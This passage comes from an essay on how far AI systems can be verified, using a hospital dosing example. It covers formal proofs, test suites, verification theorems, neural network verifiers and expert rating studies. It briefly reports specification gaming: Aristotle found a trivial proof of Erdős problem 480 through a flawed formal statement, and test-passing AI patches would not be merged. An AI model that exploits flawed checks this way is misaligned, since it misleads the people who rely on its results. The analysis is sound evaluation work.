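The kernel worked correctly in this case. It had accepted an extra axiom that amounts to trusting the compiler, which anyone can see by having Lean list the axioms the theorem depends on. Anthropic's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it can't rely on this trick.

### Whether the theorem says what was meant

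It is harder to check whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) explains that the kernel certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement. Similarly, checking a dose against the dosing formula does not confirm that the dose is safe.

A small mistake in stating a theorem can make it false or easier to prove. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) points out that the natural numbers include 0 in Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem is therefore false if it is stated for all natural numbers instead of only positive ones, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Subtraction of natural numbers also stops at zero in Lean, so 3 − 5 is 0, and 3 − 5 + 5 is 5. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) examined a widely used set of competition problems and found 16 that were unprovable as written, because of mistakes such as missing brackets. Others were easier than the originals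 because the translation left out part of the problem or added a helpful assumption. An AI system could therefore get credit for solving a hard problem when it had solved an easier one.

Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, was reported in 2025 to have solved several problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician John Baez notes that it found a trivial proof for one of them, number 480, by exploiting an error in the formal statement of the problem.

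Problem 124 is a subtler case. In the discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, Buzzard and Xue, 2025), Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, said that Aristotle's proof was correct and solved a problem Erdős really had asked, in two collections from 1997. But an earlier paper contains a harder version, which the proof doesn't appear to settle. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős had omitted a key condition, which made the problem a consequence of a known result. Bloom speculates that Erdős had written it down wrongly. If so, the Lean statement faithfully reproduced a text that didn't say what Erdős meant, and no software could have detected the error from that text alone. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Bloom often had to work out the most sensible version of an ambiguous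 problem.

Reading a theorem's statement is much less work than reading its proof. Anthropic used a program to confirm that its statement of Fermat's Last Theorem matched the one people had written, independently of Claude's proof, for Mathlib, the main community library for Lean. The statement uses only whole numbers, powers and addition, so a reader can check it in a minute. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is harder to check, because it refers to 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional groups, and a mistake in any of their definitions would change what the theorem means.

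A faithful statement with a valid proof may still be of little interest. Myers and Asher (2026) discuss a project in which people graded AI solutions to Erdős problems and found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Myers points out that formal proofs would help separate these groups, but would not help decide whether a correct solution had proved anything interesting.

### Passing the tests

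Most software has no complete specification against which it could be proved correct. Programmers instead write a test suite, a list of inputs with the outputs they expect, which is only a partial specification. Suppose the hospital tests its dosing software with weights of 50, 60 and 70 kilograms and gets the correct doses of 250, 300 and 350 milligrams. A program that lacked the 400-milligram cap would pass all three tests and then calculate a dose of 500 milligrams for a 100-kilogram patient. It could also be so badly written that nobody could safely change it later.

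METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has measured how much test suites miss. In *Research Update* (2025), it gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The agent passed the developers' tests, which it could not see, in 38 per cent of attempts. METR's staff read 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed. None was ready to use. The four that had passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main function that the developers' tests had missed. The staff estimated that fixing these four would take an average of 26 minutes each, while the tasks had taken human developers an average of 1.3 hours.

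That study was very small, and its reviewers didn't maintain the projects in question. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software problems. Epoch AI explains that the benchmark runs two sets of tests on each proposed change, or patch. One set checks whether the patch fixes the problem, and the other checks whether everything that worked before still works.

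The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests, and 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already accepted. METR didn't tell them which were which. They would have accepted only 68 per cent of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A rate of 34 per cent, for example, became a score of 50 per cent. On average, the adjusted scores were about 24 percentage points lower than the scores from the automated tests, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

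Maintainers rejected some patches over style or a project's conventions, and others because they didn't solve the problem or broke something else. The adjustment assumes that maintainers are equally harsh on good patches from either source, which may not be true. The models also had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback, and METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't have done better. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, so the gap may have changed.

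Failing the tests was much more informative than passing them. METR also showed the maintainers patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and the maintainers found a valid patch for only one of those problems. A hospital could therefore reasonably use a test suite to reject bad software automatically and have someone review whatever passes. How far it can rely on that reviewer's judgement is a separate question.

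### A proof with every output

A test suite covers a fixed list of inputs, while a checker can examine every output as the system produces it. In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) argues mathematically for attaching a proof to each output. Hasan combines the input, the output and a safety policy into one string of 0s and 1s, *x*. P(*x*) means that the output complies with the policy. K(*x*), the Kolmogorov complexity of *x*, is the length of the shortest program that prints *x*. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

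Hasan's theorem concerns any fixed formal system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list. Once *n* is large enough, the system can't prove any statement of the form

P(*x*) and K(*x*) > *n*

To see why, suppose the system could prove such a statement with *n* equal to a trillion. A short program could then go through all possible proofs until it found a proof of such a statement, and print the *x* in it. The program would contain little more than the rules of the system and the number one trillion, so it would be far shorter than a trillion digits. Yet it would print a string that, according to the proof, has no description that short.

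If a program can decide whether an output complies with a policy, running it settles the matter for that output, however complex the record that goes with it. Suppose the policy is that no dose may exceed 400 milligrams. The patient's record may be enormous and almost patternless, but a checker only has to compare one number with 400. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant output above a certain complexity, but this does not follow. The system can't prove that *x* is complex, but a verifier doesn't need to prove that to check compliance.

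If the conclusion did follow, it would also defeat Hasan's proposed remedy, which is for each output to come with its own proof of compliance. That proof would have to be in some formal system, and he concludes that some compliant outputs have no such proof. The remedy is still a good one because, as with certifying algorithms, checking a proof can be much easier than trusting whatever produced it.

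Hasan's main application is autonomous systems such as driverless cars, where a proof might show that a planned manoeuvre leaves enough distance to stop. The proof would have to start from the sensor data, so it could be valid even if the sensors had missed a pedestrian. It would also cover only that manoeuvre. If the car can't find a manoeuvre it can prove safe, it still has to do something, and guaranteeing that it will always have a safe option requires a proof about the whole system.

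## Whether good behaviour on every input can be proved

A checker can stop a bad dose as it appears. Before buying the assistant, the hospital might also want a proof that the assistant will never return a dose above 400 milligrams, whatever record it receives. Sampling can't provide this proof, because passing every test only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. Several recent papers argue that no other method can provide it either, but the theorems they rely on, though valid, concern procedures that would have to work for every possible system, and the hospital needs a proof about only one.

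### Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. If a predictor could always answer correctly, a programmer could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite, looping forever if the prediction is that it will finish and stopping if the prediction is that it won't. The predictor would be wrong about that program.

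Suppose a verifier could tell, for any dosing program, whether it ever returns more than 400 milligrams. For any program M and input *i*, we can write a dosing program that ignores the patient's record, runs M on *i*, and returns 500 milligrams if M finishes. This program exceeds the limit if M finishes and returns nothing if M runs forever. The verifier could therefore tell whether any M finishes on any *i*. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such verifier can exist.

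In 1953 Henry Rice published a proof that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property, if the property depends only on what the program computes and some programs have it while others don't. "Never returns more than 400 milligrams" and "always does what its owners intend" are both such properties. Code length is not, because two programs of different lengths can compute the same thing.

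Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, applied Rice's theorem to AI agents. Jilk treats an agent's history as a sequence of actions and inputs, labels some histories good, and assumes that a good action is always available. The theorem then implies that no automatic procedure can tell, for every agent, whether it will always choose a good action. Jilk adds that a person may still be able to prove that a particular agent always does so, such as one that never does anything. For an agent that learns, the proof would have to cover everything it might experience, and the developers would need a new proof after every change to the code.

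### Sound, complete and fast

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) builds on Rice's theorem to argue more broadly that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A verifier takes a system and either approves or rejects it. It is sound if it never approves a bad system and complete if it never rejects a good one. It is tractable if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

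Agarwal defines alignment as scoring high enough on some mathematically defined objective. The proofs apply to any objective that concerns the system's outputs over all inputs, provided that some systems meet it and others don't, and that no finite set of inputs is enough to determine whether a system meets it. The objective doesn't have to involve human values. A limit on doses, for example, satisfies these conditions if records can be of any length.

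Agarwal's "semantic barrier" is the claim that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable. This follows from Rice's theorem for systems that can carry out any computation. If a famous conjecture is true, it also holds for ordinary neural networks, because of results on worst-case verification time.

The "statistical barrier" is that a sound and tractable verifier cannot be complete. A fast verifier can try only a limited number of inputs, and a good system and a bad one may give identical outputs on all of them. In Agarwal's example, the inputs are numbers from 0 to 1, and each system outputs 1 for inputs above its threshold and 0 for the rest. A system passes if it outputs 1 on at least 95 per cent of inputs, which means its threshold is at most 0.05.

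| Input tried | Threshold 0.04 (passes, with 96%) | Threshold 0.06 (fails, with 94%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 1 |

The two systems behave differently only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A verifier that tests no input in that range must give both systems the same verdict, so it either approves the bad one or rejects the good one. More generally, testing *n* inputs always leaves a gap at least 1/(*n* + 1) wide. If the pass mark falls in the middle of that gap, a sound verifier must reject every good system whose threshold lies in the lower half of the gap.

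But a verifier that knows the pass mark would only need to try 0.05. An output of 1 means the system passes, and an output of 0 means it fails, unless its threshold is exactly 0.05. Agarwal's general bound avoids this by fixing the inputs first and choosing the pass mark afterwards. A verifier that can read the system's code can find the number 0.04 there without trying any inputs. Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the whole system, but the proof of the statistical barrier assumes that the verifier can only run it. The barrier therefore limits what testing can confirm, but not what can be proved about a system from its code.

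The three-way conflict, which Agarwal calls a trilemma, holds despite this objection because the semantic barrier is enough to establish it. Agarwal also shows that a verifier can have any two of the three properties.

| What the verifier gives up | Example | What the hospital gets |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A solver that works through every case | A correct verdict, possibly after centuries |
| Completeness | A quick calculation of how high the dose could go | Approvals it can trust, and some good systems rejected |
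| Soundness | Approving every system | Instant approvals that mean nothing |

Completeness is often the easiest property for a buyer to give up. An engineer rejects a bridge design if she can't show by calculation that it is safe, even though the bridge might have stood for a century. The hospital can likewise reject an assistant that it can't verify, as long as some useful assistant passes.

### Which hardness results still stand

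Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which add up weighted inputs and pass on the total if it is positive, or 0 if it isn't. As long as the same units are passing on positive totals, the network's output is a linear function of its inputs. A verifier can therefore divide the possible inputs into regions where this holds and find the highest output in each. A network with two inputs and one layer of 32 units has at most 529 regions, but one with 100 inputs and 100 units can have 2¹⁰⁰, about a million trillion trillion.

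A cleverer method might not need to check every input, but there is reason to doubt that any method is always fast. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that it is coNP-hard to verify that a network's output never exceeds a fixed number, even if the network has only one hidden layer. A polynomial-time method that worked for every such network would show that P = NP, meaning that whenever a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, it can also find one quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but the question was still open in December 2026.

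Some stronger claims have lost their support. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) argued that going through a network's regions one by one is essentially the fastest possible method. Their argument relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that it takes exponential time to solve 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of conditions that each involve three yes-or-no variables. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time, according to Aaronson (2026), grows roughly as exp(*n*/√log *n*) for *n* variables. Going through the regions may still be the fastest method, but this argument no longer shows it.

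The refutation doesn't make verification any faster in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm in OpenAI's paper is just an exhaustive search on every problem with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every problem that would fit in a computer's memory.

Verification can also be proved slow without relying on an unproven conjecture. Großmann cites a 2026 result on an idealised version of the transformer, the design behind most language models. Verifying even simple properties of these idealised transformers is EXPSPACE-complete, so no polynomial-time method works for all of them.

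| Claim | What it assumes | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure can verify a dose limit for every program | Nothing unproved | Proved |
| No fast procedure can verify simple properties of every idealised transformer | Nothing unproved | Proved |
| No fast procedure can verify an output limit for every ReLU network | P ≠ NP | Assumption open |
| Going through the regions is essentially the fastest method | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Assumption refuted |

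All of these results are about the worst case, so a method could still be fast on the networks people actually train and slow only on contrived ones. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, some networks stay hard to verify even after a little random noise is added to their weights. Their difficulty therefore doesn't depend on exact coincidences among the weights. These networks encode logic puzzles so that the gap between safe and unsafe grows with the size of the puzzle, and small errors in the weights almost never change the answer. Soltanalian doesn't claim that trained networks are usually this hard.

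Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, replies that the worst case is the right one to consider for very capable systems, because they will seek out situations where safeguards fail. Here Yao confuses the worst input with the worst network. A system might seek out the worst input, but a proof about all inputs already covers it. The hardness results are about the network that is hardest to verify, and a buyer can choose a different one.

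### Finite machines and restricted designs

Rice's theorem concerns programs with unlimited memory. Agarwal concedes that it does not strictly apply to deployed language models, which read a limited amount of text and calculate with limited precision. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that if every input has *L* bits and the system always finishes, a verifier can in principle try all 2^*L* inputs.

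Checking every possible input is sometimes practical. If a dosing program's only input is a weight between 0.1 and 300 kilograms, in steps of 0.1, there are 3,000 possible inputs, and a computer can check them all in an instant. If every output is good, the check proves good behaviour on every input. But if the input is a page of 3,000 characters, there are more than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰ possible pages, which is too many to check one by one.

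Melo and colleagues emphasise that the system must always halt, but the limit on inputs matters just as much. Suppose a program takes a whole number *n*, runs another program M for *n* steps, and returns 500 milligrams if M has halted by then and 100 if it hasn't. This program always halts, but deciding whether any whole number makes it return 500 would solve the halting problem for M.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, adds that an agent that runs a model in a loop may never stop, even though each run of the model does. It suggests a counter that forces the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps. It also acknowledges that making a property decidable doesn't mean the system has it.

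A more practical approach is to build the system so that the proof is easy. Melo and colleagues suggest passing every output through a judge, a program that replaces any unacceptable output with a safe default. Jilk had proposed a similar device for actions, called a deontological governor. If a short program outside the hospital's model withholds every dose above 400 milligrams, the combined system never returns such a dose, whatever the model does. The proof requires no analysis of the model, so it still holds after the supplier retrains it.

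There may be no comparable judge for written text. Großmann cites work by Ball and colleagues, who constructed language models for which no efficient filter could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. For most requirements on a care plan, the hospital couldn't write the rule the judge should apply.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, considers systems that modify their own code through an update rule that turns each program into its successor. The paper proves that, for some update rules, no procedure can tell for every program whether the update preserves its status as good or bad. Rice's theorem applies because keeping the same status is a property of what the program computes.

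The theorem doesn't support the paper's conclusion that, even when people know a system is safe now, no algorithm can determine whether its next version will be. The paper infers from this that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. In the paper's example, the property is that a program gives an answer for every input, and the update removes the answers for all inputs but one. Anyone who knows that the current program has the property therefore knows that the updated program won't. The conclusion does hold for a system that can install any program, since verifying its next version would mean verifying an arbitrary program.

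The hospital can restrict that freedom by refusing every update that arrives without a proof, which would also exclude some harmless ones, or by requiring every new version to keep the same dose limiter. Gumbau Mezquita regards such measures as sacrificing generality, speed or exactness, though losing some generality may matter little to a hospital.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues, against Melo and colleagues, that a verifier can check one finite machine but no procedure can decide whether a property holds on all possible finite machines. That is true, but a supplier needs to verify only the machines it sells. Gumbau Mezquita further states that if P ≠ PSPACE (a weaker conjecture than P ≠ NP), some checks on a single machine have no sub-exponential method. But that assumption would rule out only polynomial-time methods, and a running time can fall between polynomial and exponential, as that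 of the new 3-SAT algorithm does.

### What verifiers prove about neural networks today

Most practical verifiers calculate how high or low a network's output could go. Suppose a tiny network takes one input between 0 and 1, and two hidden units, *a* and *b*, both pass it on unchanged. The network then calculates

dose = 300 + 200*a* − 200*b*

Since *a* and *b* are always equal, the dose is always 300 milligrams. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, tracks only each unit's range. With *a* and *b* each between 0 and 1, it calculates that the dose lies between 100 and 500, so it can't confirm the 400-milligram limit. A better verifier splits the inputs at 0.5. In the lower half, *a* and *b* both lie between 0 and 0.5, so the dose lies between 200 and 400. The upper half gives the same range, so the limit holds everywhere. Further splitting can settle harder cases, but the number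 of pieces may grow exponentially.

Agarwal tried the interval method on a trained network with two inputs and 32 hidden units. The method certified the required behaviour on at most 49 per cent of the relevant region. Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the trilemma. But a network that size has at most 529 linear regions, so a complete verifier could easily check whether the behaviour holds throughout the relevant region. The experiment shows how weak the simplest method is and provides little evidence about verification in general.

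Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools performed in the latest annual competition. The winner was α,β-CROWN, from a team led by researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. It combines splitting with bounds that account for how units depend on one another. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer, lost 150 for a wrong one, and scored nothing if they ran out of time.

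A typical property in the competition is local robustness. The verifier takes one image and tries to prove that the network will assign it to the same class as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. For the hospital, this could mean proving that slight noise in one patient's X-ray can't change the model's answer from "infected" to "not infected". The proof covers infinitely many variations of that image, which no finite set of tests could. But it doesn't show that the answer is right, and it doesn't apply to another patient's X-ray.

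The networks vary greatly in size. ACAS Xu, a long-standing benchmark, consists of networks for avoiding mid-air collisions, each with only 300 hidden units. Another benchmark uses VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million adjustable numbers. The tools may time out on many of the questions about VGG-16, so its inclusion doesn't mean that they can prove much about it.

Even a successful proof may not quite describe the software that runs, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic while computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues note that when an output is extremely close to a limit, rounding can determine whether it counts as a violation. They therefore tested every claimed violation with one fixed version of the software. Verifiers can also contain bugs. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2026) recommend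 that verifiers produce proofs that a separate, more reliable program can check.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Local robustness is easy to state because it concerns only the network. People usually care more about how the network's outputs affect the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes a way to prove claims about those effects using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

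For the hospital, the world model might consist of equations for how the body absorbs and removes a drug. The specification might be that the chance of a toxic concentration in the blood stays below one in a million. The verifier would have to prove that the assistant's doses meet this specification for every patient the equations describe. Such a proof would give far more assurance of safety than a proof that no dose exceeds 400 milligrams. But if the equations leave out kidney function, a patient could still die even though the proof contains no errors. The argument from the earth sciences applies here, since nobody can prove that a world model is true.

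Melo and colleagues support a related proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to build powerful AI from components with proven safety properties. Jilk and Großmann explain why this is hard to extend to the open world. Jilk argues that developers would need to start from acceptable outcomes and work out which actions lead to them, but that neither people nor the agent can reliably predict outcomes. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a drug company optimise how two proteins bind. The work looks harmless, but a new pathogen later emerges that relies on a very similar interaction, and the same knowledge becomes dangerous. No world model written beforehand would have included that pathogen.

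Writing the specification is also difficult. Großmann points out that people disagree about what they want from AI and that their views change, partly because of the AI systems they use. A requirement such as "no harmful advice" is much harder to express mathematically than "no toxic drug concentrations", which doctors can agree on.

These objections apply most strongly to guarantees for general-purpose systems. In a narrow field, engineers may know the relevant equations well and can allow for what they don't know by assuming the worst case within some range. Researchers already do this on a small scale. Sasaki and colleagues (2026) report on a competition in which tools analyse a neural network together with the physical system it controls, which requires equations for how that system moves. Researchers are far from doing the same for a language model that talks to the public. Agarwal lists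 as an open question how strong a guarantee a sound and fast verifier could give for current language models, even over a limited set of inputs.

### Looking inside the model

In the threshold example, reading one number inside the system answered a question that testing had left open. For a large model, the equivalent would be a full explanation of how it turns inputs into outputs. Researchers call the search for such explanations interpretability. Agarwal leaves open how strong a guarantee interpretability could provide when combined with verification over a limited set of inputs.

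A less ambitious approach is to look for signs of misbehaviour in the model's internal activity. Großmann cites 2026 work by Bar-Shalom and colleagues that does this using attention maps, which show how much weight a model gives to different parts of its input.

Such tools can't yet prove that a model behaves well on every input, but they might reveal faults that ordinary tests miss. If the infection model merely recognised the portable X-ray machine, a tool that showed what the model was responding to could expose the problem without a test at a second hospital.

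The value of a clean report depends on how often the tool catches real faults. The supplier could estimate this by training some models to rely on the machine and counting how many the tool flags. Suppose it flags 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound models. If the hospital initially thought there was a 10 per cent chance that its model relied on the machine, a clean report would reduce that to about 2 per cent. This estimate may be too optimistic, because a fault that developers plant may be easier to detect than one that a model picks up from its data. The supplier also can't measure how well the tool detects faults that nobody has thought of planting.

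## Tasks with no single right answer

A proof or a checker needs a rule that separates good outputs from bad ones. The hospital has such a rule for doses, but nobody has written one for care plans. In software engineering, a test oracle is a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour, and the difficulty of finding one is called the oracle problem. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, or if working out the right output is possible in theory but too difficult in practice. Many such programs are written to find answers that nobody knows yet.

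*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) sorts oracles by where they come from. Some come from a written specification, and others from related material, such as an earlier version of the program or a second program written independently. Some rest on common knowledge, for example that a crash is nearly always a fault. When none of these is available, a person has to judge each output. The hospital could write a rule against prescribing drugs the patient is allergic to, and its software could reject a blank page, but a doctor has to judge most of the rest of a care plan.

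Any of these oracles can be wrong. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats them as useful but fallible tools, which may miss a fault or raise a false alarm. Barr and colleagues define the ground truth as an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, and accept that nobody can know it except in trivial cases. But there may be no single right care plan for such an oracle to give, whereas the trillionth digit of pi is a definite number whether or not anyone can check it.

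### Comparing the system with itself

Testers can sometimes find faults without knowing any of the right answers. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates eˣ. A tester may not know e^0.3 or e^−0.3, but does know that the two multiply to 1. If the program's two answers don't, apart from rounding, the program is faulty. This is metamorphic testing, and the rule about how the two answers should be related is a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write the general form as

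R_in(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ R_out(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂))

If the inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ are related in a certain way, the system's outputs *f*(*x*₁) and *f*(*x*₂) should be related in a corresponding way. For the care plan, *x*₁ might be a patient's record and *x*₂ the same record with long-healed injuries listed in a different order, and the advice should stay the same. Other changes should alter the plan. If a tester adds a penicillin allergy, for example, the plan should no longer include penicillin.

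Language models often fail such tests. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes a model that correctly diagnosed a chronic lung disease after testers changed some words in the question, but diagnosed fluid in the lungs after they rearranged the sentences in the question. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), changing a patient's gender or the style of the text altered models' treatment recommendations more than clinicians', although the clinical content was the same.

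Some violations, however, are false alarms. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests on three models, including GPT-4, and on average 18 per cent of the tests produced a violation. They examined 937 of these violations by hand and found that only about 60 per cent were real faults. For instance, an automatic rewording can change what a text means, so that a different answer is correct. Reordering a medical history could mislead testers in the same way, because doctors often put the most urgent problem first. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (2026) therefore proposes that testers check each relation before using it, including against clinical guidelines and real patient data.

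The assistant may write different plans from the same record, so a difference between two runs with the record in different orders is weak evidence that the order matters. The hospital could run each version 100 times. If the assistant recommends physiotherapy at home in 90 runs with one order and 60 with the other, chance alone would very rarely produce a difference that large.

If an assistant recommends a different plan after a metamorphic test changes an irrelevant detail, the two plans might both be good. The test shows that the assistant is unreliable, because its choice depends on something that shouldn't matter, but not that either plan would harm the patient. The method also misses any fault that affects both recommendations in the same way. An assistant that prescribed bed rest for everybody would pass every test in which the advice should stay the same, even though many of its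 plans would be bad.

### Four premises about open-ended tasks

Writing care plans is an open-ended task, meaning that nobody can list its inputs in advance and no agreed specification defines which outputs are acceptable. One might argue that nobody can confirm the validity of a system for such a task.

1. Nobody can list in advance the inputs that the system will receive.
2. No agreed specification fixes which outputs are acceptable.
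3. Every judge of the outputs, human or machine, is fallible.
4. A judge may make the same errors as the system.

Therefore, nobody can fully confirm that the system's outputs are valid.

Nobody can list in advance every case that a hospital's AI system will receive, whether it produces care plans or infection scores. The hospital can still estimate how often the system fails by checking a random sample of real cases. The sample will miss some rare cases, so it can only partly confirm that the system works.

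Fallible judges also leave confirmation partial, and the hospital can sometimes correct for their mistakes. Suppose a judge approves 95 per cent of good plans and 40 per cent of bad ones. If the judge approves 84 per cent of all plans, then 80 per cent of the plans are good, because

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.84

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method that builds these two approval rates into the estimate and lets them vary between kinds of output. But any error in the rates carries over into the corrected estimate. If the judge actually approves 60 per cent of bad plans, the same 84 per cent means only about 69 per cent of the plans are good.

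Errors that a judge shares with the assistant are harder to correct because they don't show up as disagreements. If both overlook the same drug interaction, the judge will approve the assistant's plan, and more verdicts from that judge won't reveal the problem. A pharmacist who reviews a random sample of the approved plans might find it, provided she doesn't overlook the interaction too. Her review would add support for the system without removing all doubt.

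When a task doesn't specify what counts as a right answer, there may be no fact for an evaluation to confirm. Suppose one doctor would send a frail patient home with daily visits from a nurse, while another would send him to a rehabilitation unit. If they disagree about where such patients recover faster, evidence about patients could settle the disagreement. But they may agree on all the facts and differ only because one gives more weight to safety and the other to independence. In that case, more evidence about recovery would not show which plan is right.

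Even in that case, the hospital can confirm some things. Anyone who knows the first doctor's standard can check whether a plan meets it. A plan that includes penicillin for a patient with a severe allergy to it fails both doctors' standards, so the hospital can reject it without choosing between them. The patient may also supply the missing standard by telling the doctors that he would rather risk a fall than leave home. The hospital is left with nothing to confirm only when reasonable standards conflict and nobody with the authority to choose between them has done so.

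This also creates a tension within the argument. A judge can be mistaken only if some standard makes another verdict correct, so where no standard applies, two judges can disagree without either being wrong. Barr and colleagues mention the philosophical view that a human oracle could be perfectly correct because correctness is simply a matter of human assessment. That view goes too far for drug allergies, but it is more plausible for the choice between safety and independence, at least when the human judge is the patient.

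### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Studies can partly show how often experts disagree about free text, and why. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts in which imaginary users described mental health problems, and collected 360 responses from four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising with a shared scoring guide. Each then separately rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it.

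Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with an intraclass correlation. It splits the variation in the ratings into three parts, which come from real differences between responses, from some raters being stricter than others, and from everything else:

ICC = response variance / (response variance + rater variance + remaining variance)

A value of 1 means the raters give identical scores, and a value near 0 means a score depends almost entirely on who gave it or on noise. By a common convention, values below 0.40 are poor. For single ratings, all eight values fell between 0.087 and 0.295. Only two of the eight qualities directly concern harm, although people sometimes quote this range as agreement on safety.

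| Quality | One psychiatrist's rating | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

Averaging over more psychiatrists would make the scores more stable. If others vary as these three do, the average of *k* psychiatrists' scores has a reliability of *k*r / (1 + (*k* − 1)r), where r is the reliability of one psychiatrist's scores. Raising the reliability for likelihood of harm from 0.161 to 0.75, which is excellent by the same convention, would take 16 psychiatrists. But the average can be stable even when psychiatrists don't agree on a standard. If half of the profession would score a response 2 and the other half 4, a large panel's average will reliably be close to 3, even though no psychiatrist would give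 that score.

The ratings of boundaries show how this can happen. One psychiatrist gave a high mark only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few responses did, and this psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 a 2. Another was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 responses that the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave 163 a 2. They could easily have agreed on whether a response contained the reminder, but they disagreed about whether it needed one.

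The low figures do not all mean that the psychiatrists were far apart, because coefficients of this kind fall when the things people rate hardly differ. Suppose two doctors each flag three of 100 care plans as dangerous, with no plan flagged by both. They agree about 94 plans, yet kappa is slightly below zero, because doctors who each flagged three plans at random would agree about as often. The low kappa is a useful warning if the purpose is to find dangerous plans, but it doesn't mean that the doctors disagree about most plans.

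A small spread of scores may also help to explain the low coefficients for the harm ratings. One psychiatrist's average was above 4.7 on both harm scales. Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score on every scale, but elsewhere they treat high harm scores as meaning more harm. If 5 was the best score, that psychiatrist thought nearly all the responses were harmless. Across all the qualities, ratings of responses about suicidal thoughts differed from the group's average by about 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for responses about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

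Jafari and colleagues conclude from interviews that the disagreement reflects different clinical philosophies, which further training would not remove. The ratings of boundaries support this, but the evidence on the other qualities is weaker. Only three psychiatrists took part, all trained in the United States. Each rated every response once, so the study can't show how closely a psychiatrist would have agreed with her own ratings a month later.

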